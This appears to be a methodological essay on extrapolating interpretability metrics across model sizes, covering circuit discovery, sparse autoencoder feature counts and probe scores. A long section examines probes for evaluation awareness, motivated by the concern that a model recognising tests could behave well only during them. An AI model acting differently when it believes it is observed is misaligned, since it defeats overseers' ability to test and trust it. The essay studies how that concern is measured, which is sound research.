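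At the circuit sizes in the table, EAP-IG's accuracy falls steadily to almost nothing as models grow, while ACDC's stays near 0.9 from 160M up. EAP-IG needed 1.5 times as many connections as ACDC to reach half the full model's accuracy at 70M, and 5 times as many at 1.4B. A researcher with only EAP-IG could reasonably conclude that larger models are harder to analyze with circuits, but much of the decline comes from the tool. Zero ablation causes a similar problem, because the larger models' circuits score near chance under it but about 0.9 when the team substitutes activations from altered prompts.

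#### A model that cannot do the task

Pythia-70M is a boundary case because it copies the right word 30% to 67% of the time, depending on how common the words are, while the other four models do so at least 92.9% of the time. A circuit metric doesn't measure the same thing in a model that often fails the task as in one that reliably succeeds. Tigges and colleagues left the 70M model out of their algorithm analysis because it doesn't learn to identify the indirect object.

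Dropping it leaves four sizes that span a factor of 8.75, less than one decade, but keeping it gives the least comparable score a large influence on the slope. Makou and colleagues kept it and qualified their results wherever it diverged, which is sensible for describing a model family but doesn't help much with fitting a line.

This problem is hard to avoid because a task used across a wide range of sizes has to be easy enough for the smallest model, which usually makes it trivial for the largest. The behaviours that make people want projections for frontier models, such as deception or long chains of reasoning, are mostly beyond a 70M-parameter model.

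#### Two ways to keep a connection

After searching for a circuit, a researcher can test it by keeping only the selected connections. Makou and colleagues call this edge-level evaluation. Most studies use source-level evaluation, which keeps every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one selected connection. This lets information flow through connections that were not selected.

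The team compared the edge-level and source-level rules on the core of each model's circuits, the connections that ACDC selected under all five word conditions. From the smallest model (70M) to the largest (1.4B), the core's accuracy falls from about 0.3 to 0.12 at edge level but rises from about 0.5 to 0.97 at source level. The source-level inflation grows from 0.22 to 0.85, so it adds directly to the slope of accuracy against model size.

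#### Circuits that change when the data change

To test whether a circuit search returns the same circuit twice, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated the search on 100 random redraws of the prompts in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The circuits overlapped by 0.561 on average and gave a different answer from the full model on 44% of inputs. With paraphrased prompts, the overlap was 0.799. The team tentatively suggests 0.8 as the minimum overlap for calling a circuit stable.

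They traced the problem to the importance scores of single connections. In GPT-2 small, the exact score of a typical connection varied between prompts by about half its average. With EAP, the original fast approximation, the variation often exceeded the average. A search then uses these noisy scores to decide whether to include each connection, so small changes in scores near the cut-off add or remove connections. For a task about years in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, seven reasonable settings gave circuits of 10 to 33 connections. Six of these circuits had nearly the same error, about 0.2, but their overlap with the most typical circuit ranged from 0.086 to 1.

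ACDC has the same weakness. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), changing only the order in which it searches attention heads within a layer produced substantially different circuits at the same threshold. Better tools may remove part of the variation. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) proposes CEAP, whose circuits overlap across resampled data at least as much as those of EAP-IG on GPT-2 and Pythia models. It also finds that different sentence templates for one task activate different circuits, and recommends a separate search for each template.

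Stability itself may change with model size. Méloux and colleagues found less of it in the Llama models than in the smaller GPT-2, but those models differ in developer as well as size. The last column of the Pythia table is better evidence, with overlap between repeated runs falling by half as the models get larger. Tigges and colleagues, however, found that larger Pythia models keep a steadier set of components during training. The two findings can both hold because Tigges and colleagues compared components across checkpoints, while Makou and colleagues compared connections across samples of words.

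Lower overlap may not mean that a larger model is harder to understand. Makou and colleagues tested circuits from one run on the data of another, and they did about equally well, with accuracy ratios from 0.990 to 1.017. They suggest that larger models have more redundant routes and that the search picks one set out of many that work. To check that their method can detect real differences, they trained small transformers to use two separate mechanisms, and the method told them apart. They tested only copying and, in a smaller replication, verb agreement. If their explanation is right, projecting the falling overlap to a frontier model would predict more alternatives for the search to choose from, not a loss of interpretability.

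### Feature counts and where researchers stop

The designer of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) chooses how many entries, called latents, its dictionary has. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on numerical representations of scientific abstracts, all from one OpenAI embedding model. They focused on three SAEs, with 3,072, 6,144 and 9,216 latents, and in each one every latent fired on at least one abstract. Counting active latents would therefore give the same embedding model 3,072, 6,144 or 9,216 features, depending only on which SAE was used.

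Those sizes are two, four and six times the length of the SAE's input vector. Scaling the dictionary with the vector length is a natural convention, but it builds a trend with model size into the feature count. Pythia's activation vectors have 512 entries at 70M and 2,048 at 1.4B. A researcher who gave every model a dictionary eight times that long would count 4,096 features in the smaller model and 16,384 in the larger one if every latent fired, a fourfold rise due entirely to the larger model's longer activation vectors.

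A less arbitrary rule is to enlarge the dictionary until the SAE reconstructs the activations to a chosen accuracy. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, showed how the error depends on the number of latents n and on k, the number that may be active at once. They used activations from GPT-4. Their error is the mean squared error divided by the error of always guessing the average activation, so 1 is useless and 0 is perfect. The fit is

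L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k·ln k + β_n·ln n + γ·ln k·ln n) + exp(ζ + η·ln k),

with α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. For a fixed k, the left-hand term is a power law in n. The right-hand term doesn't contain n, so it is a floor that no dictionary can get below.

With 32 active latents, the exponent on n is −0.017 − 0.042 × ln 32, or −0.163, and the floor is 0.199. Halving the part of the error above the floor takes about 71 times as many latents. The law therefore gives very different counts for small changes in the target:

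| Target error | Latents needed (k = 32) |
|---|---|
| 0.36 | about 0.9 million |
| 0.30 | about 16 million |
| 0.25 | about 1 billion |
| below 0.199 | no dictionary is large enough |

The largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained had 16 million latents, so the figure of a billion is itself an extrapolation. All four rows describe the same layer of the same model.

Gao and colleagues also trained SAEs on a series of models that share GPT-4's architecture and training setup. Larger models needed more latents to reach the same error, and the error fell more slowly as latents were added. This is evidence that the activations of larger models are harder for SAEs to reconstruct. But because the rates differ, the size of the gap depends on the error target. Suppose the error above the floor falls as n^(−0.16) in a small model and n^(−0.12) in a large one, where n is the number of latents. Halving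 the target for this error multiplies the number of latents needed by 76 in the small model and by about 320 in the large one. The stricter target therefore increases the ratio between the two counts by a factor of about four and makes the fitted trend with model size steeper.

Latents that never fire complicate the count further. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead if it hasn't activated in 10 million tokens. They cite another team's earlier SAE in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive. In their own tests, up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures, compared with 7% in a 16-million-latent SAE trained with countermeasures. A count of live latents therefore depends partly on how well a team trains its SAEs.

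Quality scores, like counts, depend on the choice of scale. Gao and colleagues replaced activations in GPT-4 with the reconstruction from their 16-million-latent SAE. The result scored 98.2% on a common scale where 0% is the loss with those activations set to zero and 100% is the loss of the intact model. Setting the activations to zero damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well. By another measure, GPT-4 with the SAE inserted predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation.

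#### Features that take up many latents

The count so far rests on the assumption that one latent stands for one feature. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) examines the possibility that some features are continuous shapes, such as a circle, instead of single on-or-off directions. In its experiments, small SAEs trained on points around a circle kept reducing their loss by using more latents, each covering a shorter arc, and could use dozens for the one circle.

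Their model treats training as allocating latents among features. Suppose feature i occurs with a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)), and n_i latents reduce the loss on that feature to n_i^(−β). Training should place each new latent where it reduces the total loss most. At the best allocation, one more latent would reduce the total loss by the same amount whichever feature it went to, which makes n_i proportional to i^(−(1+α)/(1+β)).

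If α is smaller than β, enough latents go to rare features that the number of features discovered grows in proportion to the dictionary size N. If β is smaller than α, the few most common features take a fixed fraction of the latents at every dictionary size, and the number of features discovered grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1 the exponent is 0.73, so a dictionary ten times larger finds 5.4 times as many features. In one of the paper's simulations, where only the most common feature was a continuous shape, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features.

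Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real SAEs behave like this, because nobody has measured the two exponents in a real model. They found that SAEs stopped adding latents early when the points varied in their distance from the centre as well as their position around it. If features in language models have that form, the problem may be small. But even the possibility that the ratio of features to latents changes with dictionary size makes a projection uncertain. Larger models call for larger dictionaries, so the count of latents could drift further from the number of features at the sizes a researcher wants to forecast.

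#### Two seeds, two dictionaries

SAE training starts from random weights, so a different seed gives a different dictionary. O'Neill and colleagues note from earlier work that some features recur between independently trained SAEs. But Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B and differing only in the seed, shared about 30% of their features.

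At that rate, two such SAEs together contain about 223,000 distinct entries, 1.7 times as many as either alone, and a third would add more. Entries found in only one run may be real features that the other run missed, or arbitrary ways of dividing up the same information. Either way, the count from a single run does not estimate a fixed number of features in the model.

A projected feature count can still help someone budget compute for training an SAE on a much larger model. The scaling law estimates how many latents the same recipe will need to reach the same error, with the same k and at a comparable layer. The projection doesn't estimate how many concepts the larger model has.

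### Probe scores

A probe's AUROC has the same definition for every model, but what it measures can still change with model size because of the finite test set, the search over layers, and the text that researchers feed to the model.

#### Sampling error

James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published a standard formula for the error of an AUROC in 1982. With A for the score, m positive and n negative items,

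SE = √( [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (m·n) ),

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) approximates the chance that two random positive items both score above one negative, and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) the chance that one positive scores above two negatives. Manek's evaluation-awareness probes have scores near 0.75 on a test set of 400 prompts. With 200 items of each kind, Q₁ is 0.600 and Q₂ is 0.643. The three terms in the bracket are 0.19, 7.46 and 15.99, which sum to 23.64. Dividing by 40,000 and taking the square root gives 0.024, or a 95% range of about ±0.05 around each score.

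The six Qwen2.5 scores missed their fitted line by 0.047 on average. Sampling error of 0.024 accounts for about a quarter of the variance around the line, so a larger test set would narrow the projection only a little. The rest comes from differences between the models or from the measuring procedure. If every model is tested on the same prompts, their sampling errors tend to be correlated, so comparisons between models are more precise than ±0.05 suggests.

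The formula also shows that precision changes with the score. At an AUROC of 0.95, the same 400 prompts give a standard error of 0.011, half as large as at 0.75. On the logarithmic scale of a power law, however, the stronger probe is measured less precisely. The uncertainty is about 10% of the weaker probe's error (1 − AUROC) of 0.25, and about 23% of the stronger probe's error of 0.05. Where probes improve with size, the largest models therefore give the noisiest points in the fit, and those points are also the closest to the forecast.

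#### Choosing the best layer

Researchers commonly train a probe on every layer and report the best score, as Manek did. This score tends to overstate the layer's true quality, because picking the highest of several noisy scores favors those with upward errors. The overstatement grows with the number of layers, and Pythia-70M has 6 layers while Pythia-1.4B has 24. If all layers were equally good and their errors were independent, the best of 6 would exceed the true score by 1.27 standard errors on average, and the best of 24 by 1.95. With a standard error of 0.024, these are 0.031 and 0.047, so the larger model would appear 0.016 better even if the two models were equally good.

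This is close to a worst case. Neighbouring layers hold similar activations, so their errors are similar, and picking the highest-scoring layer inflates the score less than it would if the errors were independent. Choosing the layer on one part of the data and scoring it on another avoids this inflation.

In November 2026, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues measured the bias in *Character Information in Language Models*. They probed 16 open models from seven families, with 0.6B to 14B parameters, for facts about spelling, such as a word's last letter. The best accuracy (not AUROC) over layers was 0.001 to 0.019 higher than the accuracy with held-out layer selection, depending on the task. The gap did not grow with model depth, but the team probed 12 evenly spaced layers in every model, so deep models had no more chances at a high score than shallow ones. This removes the cause of the size-dependent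 bias, so the small gaps don't show that the bias is small in studies that search every layer. A bias of 0.019 would also be almost as large as the 0.02 margin within which Wu and Wei counted a forecast as good, though that margin applies to a different score.

Acharya and colleagues found a more serious problem with using the best layer. When they asked models for a word's last letter and probed the position where the answer would come, accuracy peaked twice. The first peak, at about 10% of the model's depth, was equally high at every size, while the second, in the latter half of the network, rose with size. The best layer in small models can therefore be an early one, where the probe probably reads spelling copied from the word, while in large models it is a late one, where the signal appears mostly because the prompt asked for the letter. A plot of best-layer accuracy against size would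 combine these two different signals in one trend. When the team probed only the first quarter of the layers, accuracy no longer grew with size.

#### Shortcuts and ceilings

A probe can also score well for reasons unrelated to the property under study. In the same experiments, the length of a word predicted how often a given letter occurred in it with 44% accuracy, compared with 31% for always guessing the most common count. The team had caused this by making sure the sample included enough words with three occurrences of a letter, because such words tend to be long. When they compared each probe with the best predictor that uses only the word, most models no longer showed any ability to count letters. The team had to redesign the test before the probes measured counting.

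Scores near the maximum can create a false trend. Acharya and colleagues compared probe accuracy with the accuracy of the model's own answers. For the last letter, the gap shrank from 0.42 in the smallest models to 0.01 in the largest, and its correlation with model size was −0.81. But the probe's accuracy was already 0.99 to 1.00 in the largest models, so any improvement in the model's answers had to shrink the gap. On the logit scale, which doesn't compress differences near 1, the correlation was −0.31 (p = 0.24). The team had written down beforehand that they would drop the claim in that case, and they did.

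#### Labels, prompts and templates

A linear probe has one weight for each entry in the activation vector, so a probe on a wider model has more weights and can fit noise more easily when trained on the same labelled examples. The difficulty of training can therefore change with model width even if the number of labels stays constant. Wu and Wei treat the number of labels as a separate scaling variable.

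The benefit of more training data depends on how much a study starts with. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained lie detectors on four models between 24B and 72B with 100 to 3,000 queries each, and found that more data helped modestly. The gain can be much larger when a study starts with very few examples. Acharya and colleagues first used a pool of about 100 words, which left about 26 for training. Their Qwen3-8B probe for the most frequent letter scored 0.358 on unseen words, and 0.845 with a pool of 6,000 words. They caution that other settings changed between the two runs.

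The text around the test item also affects the measurement. In one experiment, changing the words before a test word from "The word" to "In the word" moved accuracy at that word by 0.02 to 0.05, although the word and its tokens stayed the same. Chat models receive much more added text, because developers wrap every user message in fixed markup called a chat template. Templates differ between families, and base models don't normally use one. A probe that reads the final token of a prompt may therefore read a piece of markup in one model and an ordinary word in another. Within a family whose members share a template, much of the shift may cancel, but it won't when a researcher fits a trend to base models and projects it to a deployed assistant.

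Models of different sizes can also respond to the same prompt differently. When given an unfinished sentence and no worked examples, the larger models in the study tended to continue the sentence instead of answering, so Acharya and colleagues included three examples in the prompt whenever they scored the models' own answers.

Software errors can also make a metric measure something different in one model family than in others. Programs that process several prompts at once pad the shorter ones with filler tokens. Gemma 2's software puts the filler on the left, but the team's code assumed it was on the right, so the code read the wrong token for that family only. Under the faulty scoring, Gemma-2-9B named a word's first letter correctly 9.8% of the time, compared with 100% when the team let it write freely. The error grew as the team added examples to the prompt.

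## Pooling model families into one trend

The third premise is that all the measured models lie on one curve. A single family rarely has more than a handful of sizes, so researchers often combine families to get more points over a wider range of sizes. The best-documented dispute about this practice concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use. Safety teams care about it because a model that recognises tests could behave well only during them.

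### A power law over 15 models

In September 2025, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues reported in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* that evaluation awareness follows a power law in model size. They built their probes from 203 pairs of synthetic prompts, each contrasting a test with ordinary use (deployment). At every layer, they took the difference between the average activations for the test and deployment versions, which gave them a direction in activation space. They then measured how far the activations from 400 other prompts pointed along that direction. Those prompts came from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), which labels each one as test or deployment.

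For each model, the plotted score is the distance between its best layer's AUROC and 0.5, so an AUROC of 0.30 counts the same as one of 0.70. This is reasonable for a probe whose sign has no fixed meaning, but the score can never be negative, so noise alone pushes it above zero.

The scores rose with model size from 0.27B to 70B. The team concluded that differences between families are minor, that size matters more than family, and that the power law allows forecasts of "deceptive behavior in future larger models". A later forum post, *where we are on evaluation awareness*, cites the power law as a reason to expect the problem to get worse with scale.

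The abstract refers to 15 models from four families, but the models that the team names for those families come to ten:

| Family | Sizes named | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (Google) | 0.27B, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 8B, 70B | 2 |
| Phi-3 (Microsoft) | 3.6B, 14B | 2 |
| GPT-OSS (OpenAI) | 20B | 1 |

The team also tested "several" Qwen 2.5 models but left them out of the main fit. If there were five, the total would be 15, but that is a guess because the paper doesn't give the number.

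The paper also gives no exponent, coefficients, interval or table of scores. Its evidence for the law is a scatter plot with a smoothed trend line. Without an exponent, nobody can calculate what the law predicts for a larger model or use a new measurement to refute it. The horizontal position of one point is also debatable, because GPT-OSS is plotted at 20B, roughly its total parameter count, although it uses only about 3.6 billion parameters at a time.

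### Six sizes of Qwen 2.5

Manek repeated the procedure in June 2026 on 11 models: six sizes of Qwen 2.5, three of Gemma 2 and two of Llama 3.2. The Qwen AUROC rose up to 3B, dropped at 7B, partly recovered at 14B and fell slightly at 32B. The Gemma 2 AUROC fell with each increase in size. The Qwen drop from 3B to 7B is about three times its sampling error, and the total fall across Gemma 2 is more than four times its sampling error. The smaller Qwen changes could be noise.

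The layer of the best probe also moved. Manek expresses its position as a fraction of the model's depth:

| Model | Best AUROC | Depth of the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.02 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 |
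| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.43 |

In Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, the peak is near the end of the mid-sized or smaller models and much earlier in the largest. Manek cautiously suggests that larger models may represent the evaluation context more abstractly and have it available sooner. But in the 14B Qwen model, a depth of 0.02 is the first of 48 layers, where the model has barely begun to combine words into context. A probe that averages over all the tokens there probably detects which words and symbols a prompt contains, while the 1.5B probe uses activations that have passed through nearly the whole network. If so, the Qwen line joins scores for two different signals.

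Chaudhary and colleagues had already seen part of this pattern. They found that Qwen 2.5 32B peaked at layer 2, the same layer as Manek's 32B peak. Their largest Gemma 3 model peaked at layer 3, and they treated it as an outlier from its family. Given Manek's results, it looks more like another large model with an early peak.

Manek's results show that the original trend does not extend to Qwen 2.5 or Gemma 2. They do not refute the trend on the models originally studied, because the two main analyses have no model in common. Manek also says the earlier work typically covered one or two sizes per family, which is true of three families but not of Gemma 3.

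#### Contamination

Chaudhary and colleagues excluded Qwen because its scores were anomalous, which they linked to earlier reports that Qwen models had seen benchmark data in training. Manek pointed out that those reports concerned mathematics benchmarks, and ran two checks on the benchmark in question.

In the first test, each model received the opening 60% of each of 50 SAD questions and had to complete them. A model that had memorised the questions would reproduce the missing 40%. The overlap score (ROUGE-L, where 1 is a perfect match) was between 0.114 and 0.158 for all 11 models. Qwen models had the three highest scores, but the gaps between families were small compared with the variation from question to question.

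The second check used perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. Manek divided each model's perplexity on 100 questions from the benchmark by its perplexity on 100 comparable questions from elsewhere in SAD. A ratio below 1 would suggest familiarity with the benchmark, but the ratios ranged from 1.18 to 6.31.

This rules out simple memorisation fairly well, but the second check is weaker than the first. The benchmark questions may be harder to predict than the comparison questions, so a model that had seen them could still have a ratio above 1. Some comparison questions also share text with the benchmark, as Manek notes. Qwen's ratio falls from 2.05 at 0.5B to 1.18 at 32B, with one reversal at 14B. Either growing familiarity with the benchmark or larger models' general skill at predicting unusual text would produce that pattern. Neither check can detect looser exposure,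 such as training on articles about how developers test AI models.

The checks also do not show what the probe detects. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested probes on prompts that vary format and purpose separately. The probes responded overwhelmingly to the structured layout typical of benchmarks and failed to generalise to free-form prompts. A model can detect multiple-choice formatting without contamination, so a trend in these scores could reflect how clearly models represent layout.

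### The same models in two studies

A second set of scores from June 2026 makes it possible to check individual points. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, ran the same kind of probe on a subset of the same SAD questions. They list base models and instruction-tuned models (those with further training to follow requests) separately. Manek does not state which variant each score belongs to. Four models appear in both studies:

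| Model | Manek | Nayan and colleagues, base | Nayan and colleagues, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.770 | 0.860 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.757 | 0.696 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.675 | 0.687 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.755 | 0.707 |

Manek's Llama scores match the instruction-tuned column to within 0.013, and the best layers agree too. The 1B model leads the 3B model by 0.16 after instruction tuning but by only 0.01 before it, so a fit that mixed base and instruction-tuned models could create or hide a trend.

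The Gemma 2 scores match neither column. Manek's fall by 0.096 from 2B to 9B, while those of Nayan and colleagues rise by 0.080 for the base models and 0.020 for the instruction-tuned ones. The best layer for the 9B model is next to last in one study and layer 4 in the other. Sampling error could explain some of the gap, since each score is uncertain by about ±0.05 and the test questions differ. But the two teams followed the same published recipe and still disagree about whether the metric rises or falls from 2B to 9B. Nayan and colleagues report no probe score for the 27B model, the last point in Manek's decline.

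One cause may be the way the probe was built. Nayan and colleagues also trained an ordinary classifier directly on SAD prompts from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. It reached an AUROC of 0.996 on held-out prompts, compared with 0.707 for the direction built from the synthetic pairs, so the 9B activations evidently separate the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly. The 0.707 measures how well a direction found on one set of prompts transfers to another, and that transfer can change with model size for reasons unrelated to awareness.

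The scores of Nayan and colleagues partly support Chaudhary and colleagues. Instruction-tuned Gemma 3, the family with the most points in the original fit, rises from 0.680 at 1B to 0.755 at 4B and 0.810 at 12B. The base versions do not rise steadily (0.761, 0.773 and 0.696). The instruction-tuned models do not rise steadily either on Devbunova's prompts, which separate format from purpose (0.745, 0.673 and 0.728).

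Pooling each team's models gives a different trend. A line fitted to the 17 instruction-tuned models that Nayan and colleagues probed (with Qwen 3's "thinking" mode off) has a slope of +0.001 per tenfold increase in size, with a 95% interval of about −0.06 to +0.07. A line fitted to Manek's 11 models has a slope of −0.07, with an interval of −0.15 to +0.01. Chaudhary and colleagues report a clear rise. The main difference between these pooled trends is the choice of model families.

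### How falling families can make a rising line

A trend that holds within each model family can weaken or reverse when the families are pooled, even if every score is exact. This is called Simpson's paradox. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), a study of how longer reasoning can make models less accurate, includes a dataset built to show it. In that dataset, hours of study correlate with grades at +0.63 across all the students, but at about −0.96 within each subgroup.

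The same can happen with model families. These scores are invented:

| Family | Sizes | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5B, 1B, 2B | 0.62, 0.61, 0.60 |
| B | 4B, 8B, 16B | 0.72, 0.71, 0.70 |
| C | 32B, 64B, 128B | 0.82, 0.81, 0.80 |

Within each family, AUROC falls by 0.01 each time model size doubles. But a line fitted to all nine models rises by 0.029 per doubling, with a correlation of 0.91 and a p-value below 0.001. At 1,024B, this pooled line predicts an AUROC of 0.91, with a 95% prediction interval from 0.79 to 1.04. Family C's own line predicts 0.77, which is below that interval.

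The reversal happens because family C scores higher than family A for some reason other than size, such as better training data, and also happens to contain the larger models. The pooled slope is a weighted average of two slopes:

b_pooled = (S_between · b_between + S_within · b_within) / (S_between + S_within)

Here b_between is the slope through the family averages, weighted by the number of models in each family, and b_within is the common slope inside families. S_between and S_within are the between-family and within-family parts of Sxx, the spread of the log sizes. In the example, with size measured in doublings, S_between is 54 and S_within is 6, so b_between gets 90% of the weight. The pooled slope is (54 × 0.0333 − 6 × 0.01) / 60 = 0.029.

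Because the weights depend only on the sizes, they can be calculated for the ten models that Chaudhary and colleagues name, even without the models' scores. If the trend were an ordinary least-squares line on a logarithmic size axis, differences between family averages would get 29% of the weight and the slope within Gemma 3 would get 57%. Llama 3.1 and Phi-3 would share the remaining 14%, and GPT-OSS has no slope of its own because it has only one size. Simpson's paradox could still contribute, but the main problem is probably that a trend presented as holding across four families would get more than half of its weight from Gemma 3, whose largest model, as Chaudhary and colleagues report, departs from the family's pattern.

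Even without a reversal, family can matter much more than size. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) examines how small models handle questions they may not be able to answer. Doubling the parameter count within the Qwen family moved one of the study's measures by about 1.4 percentage points, while switching to another family at a smaller size moved it by about 19. This is one comparison on one set of trivia questions, but a pooled fit over those models would mostly reflect which family had which sizes. Families can also differ in slope, as Wu and Wei found for all five of theirs.

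### Why relatives are not independent points

The regression formulas assume that each model's deviation from the line is independent of the others'. Models from one family share training data, architecture and a development team, so if one scores above the line, the others in its family probably do too.

*The One-Word Census* (2026) provides evidence of a modest family resemblance from outside interpretability. It collected one-word answers from 105 language models and measured how often two models gave the same uncommon answer. Of the 93 models with at least one relative in the sample, 56 were most similar to a relative, compared with about 43 expected by chance.

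A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much information this costs. Suppose each family contributes m models, and the deviations of two relatives have a correlation of ρ. Then n models determine the average height of the line about as well as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent models would. Twelve models from three families, with ρ = 0.6, are worth 12/2.8, or about 4.3. Adding more sizes from the same families barely helps. With ρ at 0.6, even a hundred sizes from each of the three would be worth only about five independent models.

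Deviations shared by a whole family distort the slope within that family less, because an offset that raises every member equally leaves the slope unchanged. They most distort the part of the pooled slope that comes from differences between families, where each family counts as roughly one observation. In the invented example, the p-value was below 0.001 because the test treated the nine models as independent. A permutation test on the order of the three family averages cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.33.

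A mixed-effects regression takes this grouping into account. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), an evaluation of how well models answer questions in many languages, uses one to relate accuracy to size. In simplified form, the model for family f is

y = (β₀ + b₀f) + (β₁ + b₁f) · x + error,

where x is the logarithm of the size. β₀ and β₁ describe the average family, while b₀f and b₁f are family f's departures from it in height and slope. A prediction for a new family has to include the spread of both departures. The spread in slope matters more the further out x goes. Four families leave about three degrees of freedom for estimating each spread, however many models each one contains, and GPT-OSS, with a single size, adds nothing on slopes.

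### The case for pooling, and for leaving out Qwen

Some projections need several families. Outside researchers usually want to forecast a closed model from a developer whose smaller models they have never probed, and a line fitted to Qwen 2.5 can't be used to estimate how far another developer's models may lie from it. Pooling also widens the range of sizes, from a factor of less than 9 for Llama 3.1 alone to 260 for the ten named models. A rise in a metric across every family, despite different data and architectures, would be better evidence for an effect of size than a rise in one. Chaudhary and colleagues also included only instruction-tuned models, which removes differences due to instruction tuning that are large in the Llama 3.2 scores.

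There is also some evidence that behavioural test detection improves with size across pooled families. When Nayan and colleagues asked models directly whether chat transcripts came from tests, AUROC rose by about 0.07 per tenfold increase in size. But instruction tuning added 0.05 to 0.17 within a family, so they describe detection as driven mainly by training. Across their models, this behavioural score had almost no correlation with the probe score (−0.11), so its rise does not support the trend in the probes.

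Leaving out Qwen was defensible in principle, because a model that has seen a benchmark in training may owe its score to memorization, and one contaminated family can distort a small sample. Chaudhary and colleagues disclosed the exclusion and published the Qwen results in an appendix, which shows that the scores do not rise with size. That disclosure gave Manek a specific claim to test.

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues identified the problem with Qwen from the scores themselves. Dropping a family because it departs from a trend makes the remaining families agree better, whether or not the family was contaminated. Qwen also appears to have been part of the original plan, since an abstract in their forum post about the work proposes to study "the Qwen and LLaMA families". They kept the 27B Gemma 3 model, although its early peak resembled Qwen's and they suspected a shared cause. Checking every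 family for contamination before the fit would have given a reason for exclusion that did not depend on the trend.

Pooling more families does not narrow the forecast much. The 17 instruction-tuned models from Nayan and colleagues scatter around their flat line by about 0.055. Extending that line to one trillion parameters gives a 95% prediction interval of roughly 0.53 to 0.93, compared with 0.48 to 0.98 from Manek's six Qwen models. The pooled interval is still too narrow, because the calculation treats the 17 related models as independent.

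## Size mixed with training tokens, distillation and data

The fourth premise is that the measured models differ only in size. In most families, they also differ in how much text they were trained on, whether a larger model helped train them, and the details of the training recipe. Any of these that changes with size and affects the metric is a confounder, because the effect of size estimated by a regression on size alone will include the confounder's effect.

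### The bias from a variable left out

Let T be the number of training tokens, and suppose that a metric depends on both size and tokens:

y = a + b · log N + c · log T

With base-10 logarithms, b is the effect of ten times as many parameters at a fixed number of tokens, and c is the effect of ten times as many tokens at a fixed size. Developers often give larger models more tokens. If the budget follows T = k · N^γ, then log T = log k + γ · log N, and substituting this gives

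y = (a + c · log k) + (b + c · γ) · log N.

The metric is still a straight line in log N, but its slope is b + cγ instead of b, and the plot doesn't show the error. Statisticians call the extra cγ omitted-variable bias. It disappears only if tokens have no effect on the metric (c = 0) or if every size gets the same budget (γ = 0). Real budgets don't follow an exact power law, so in practice γ is the slope of a line fitted to log T against log N over the same models.

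The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (Google DeepMind, 2025) lists 2, 4, 12 and 14 trillion training tokens for the 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B models, so the slope of log tokens on log size is γ = 0.64. If a probe's AUROC rises by 0.020 for each tenfold increase in size and by 0.030 for each tenfold increase in tokens, a line fitted to AUROC against log size for the four models has a slope of 0.020 + 0.030 × 0.64 = 0.039, almost twice the effect of size alone.

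Extending that line to a 270B model adds 0.039 to the 27B score. The forecast is right only if the 270B model also gets the tokens that the trend implies, 14 × 10^0.64, or 61 trillion. If the developer stops at 15 trillion, the true gain is 0.021. In general the forecast is off by

c · log(T implied by the trend / T actually used),

which here is 0.030 × log(61/15) = 0.018. That is nearly the whole margin that Wu and Wei allowed for a good forecast.

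More sizes from the same family would not reveal the problem. If the budgets follow the power law exactly, the data determine only the sum b + cγ, and every pair of effects with the same sum fits equally well. These four pairs all give a slope of 0.039 within the family:

| Effect of size (b) | Effect of tokens (c) | Change from 27B to a 270B model with 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.039 | 0 | +0.039 |
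| 0.020 | 0.030 | +0.021 |
| 0 | 0.061 | +0.002 |
| −0.020 | 0.092 | −0.017 |

In the last row, larger models are harder to probe, yet the family shows a rising trend.

Gemma 3's token budgets deviate slightly from the power law, so a regression on both size and tokens can in principle separate their effects. The variance of the estimated b is then σ² / (Sxx · (1 − r²)), where r is the correlation between log N and log T. For Gemma 3, r is 0.98, which makes the variance 26 times as large as it would be if size and tokens were uncorrelated. Offsetting this would take about 26 times as many sizes. The regression also has three constants, so four sizes leave one degree of freedom and a t multiplier of 12.7. With only three sizes, as in Gemma 2, the regression fits every point exactly, whatever the scores are.

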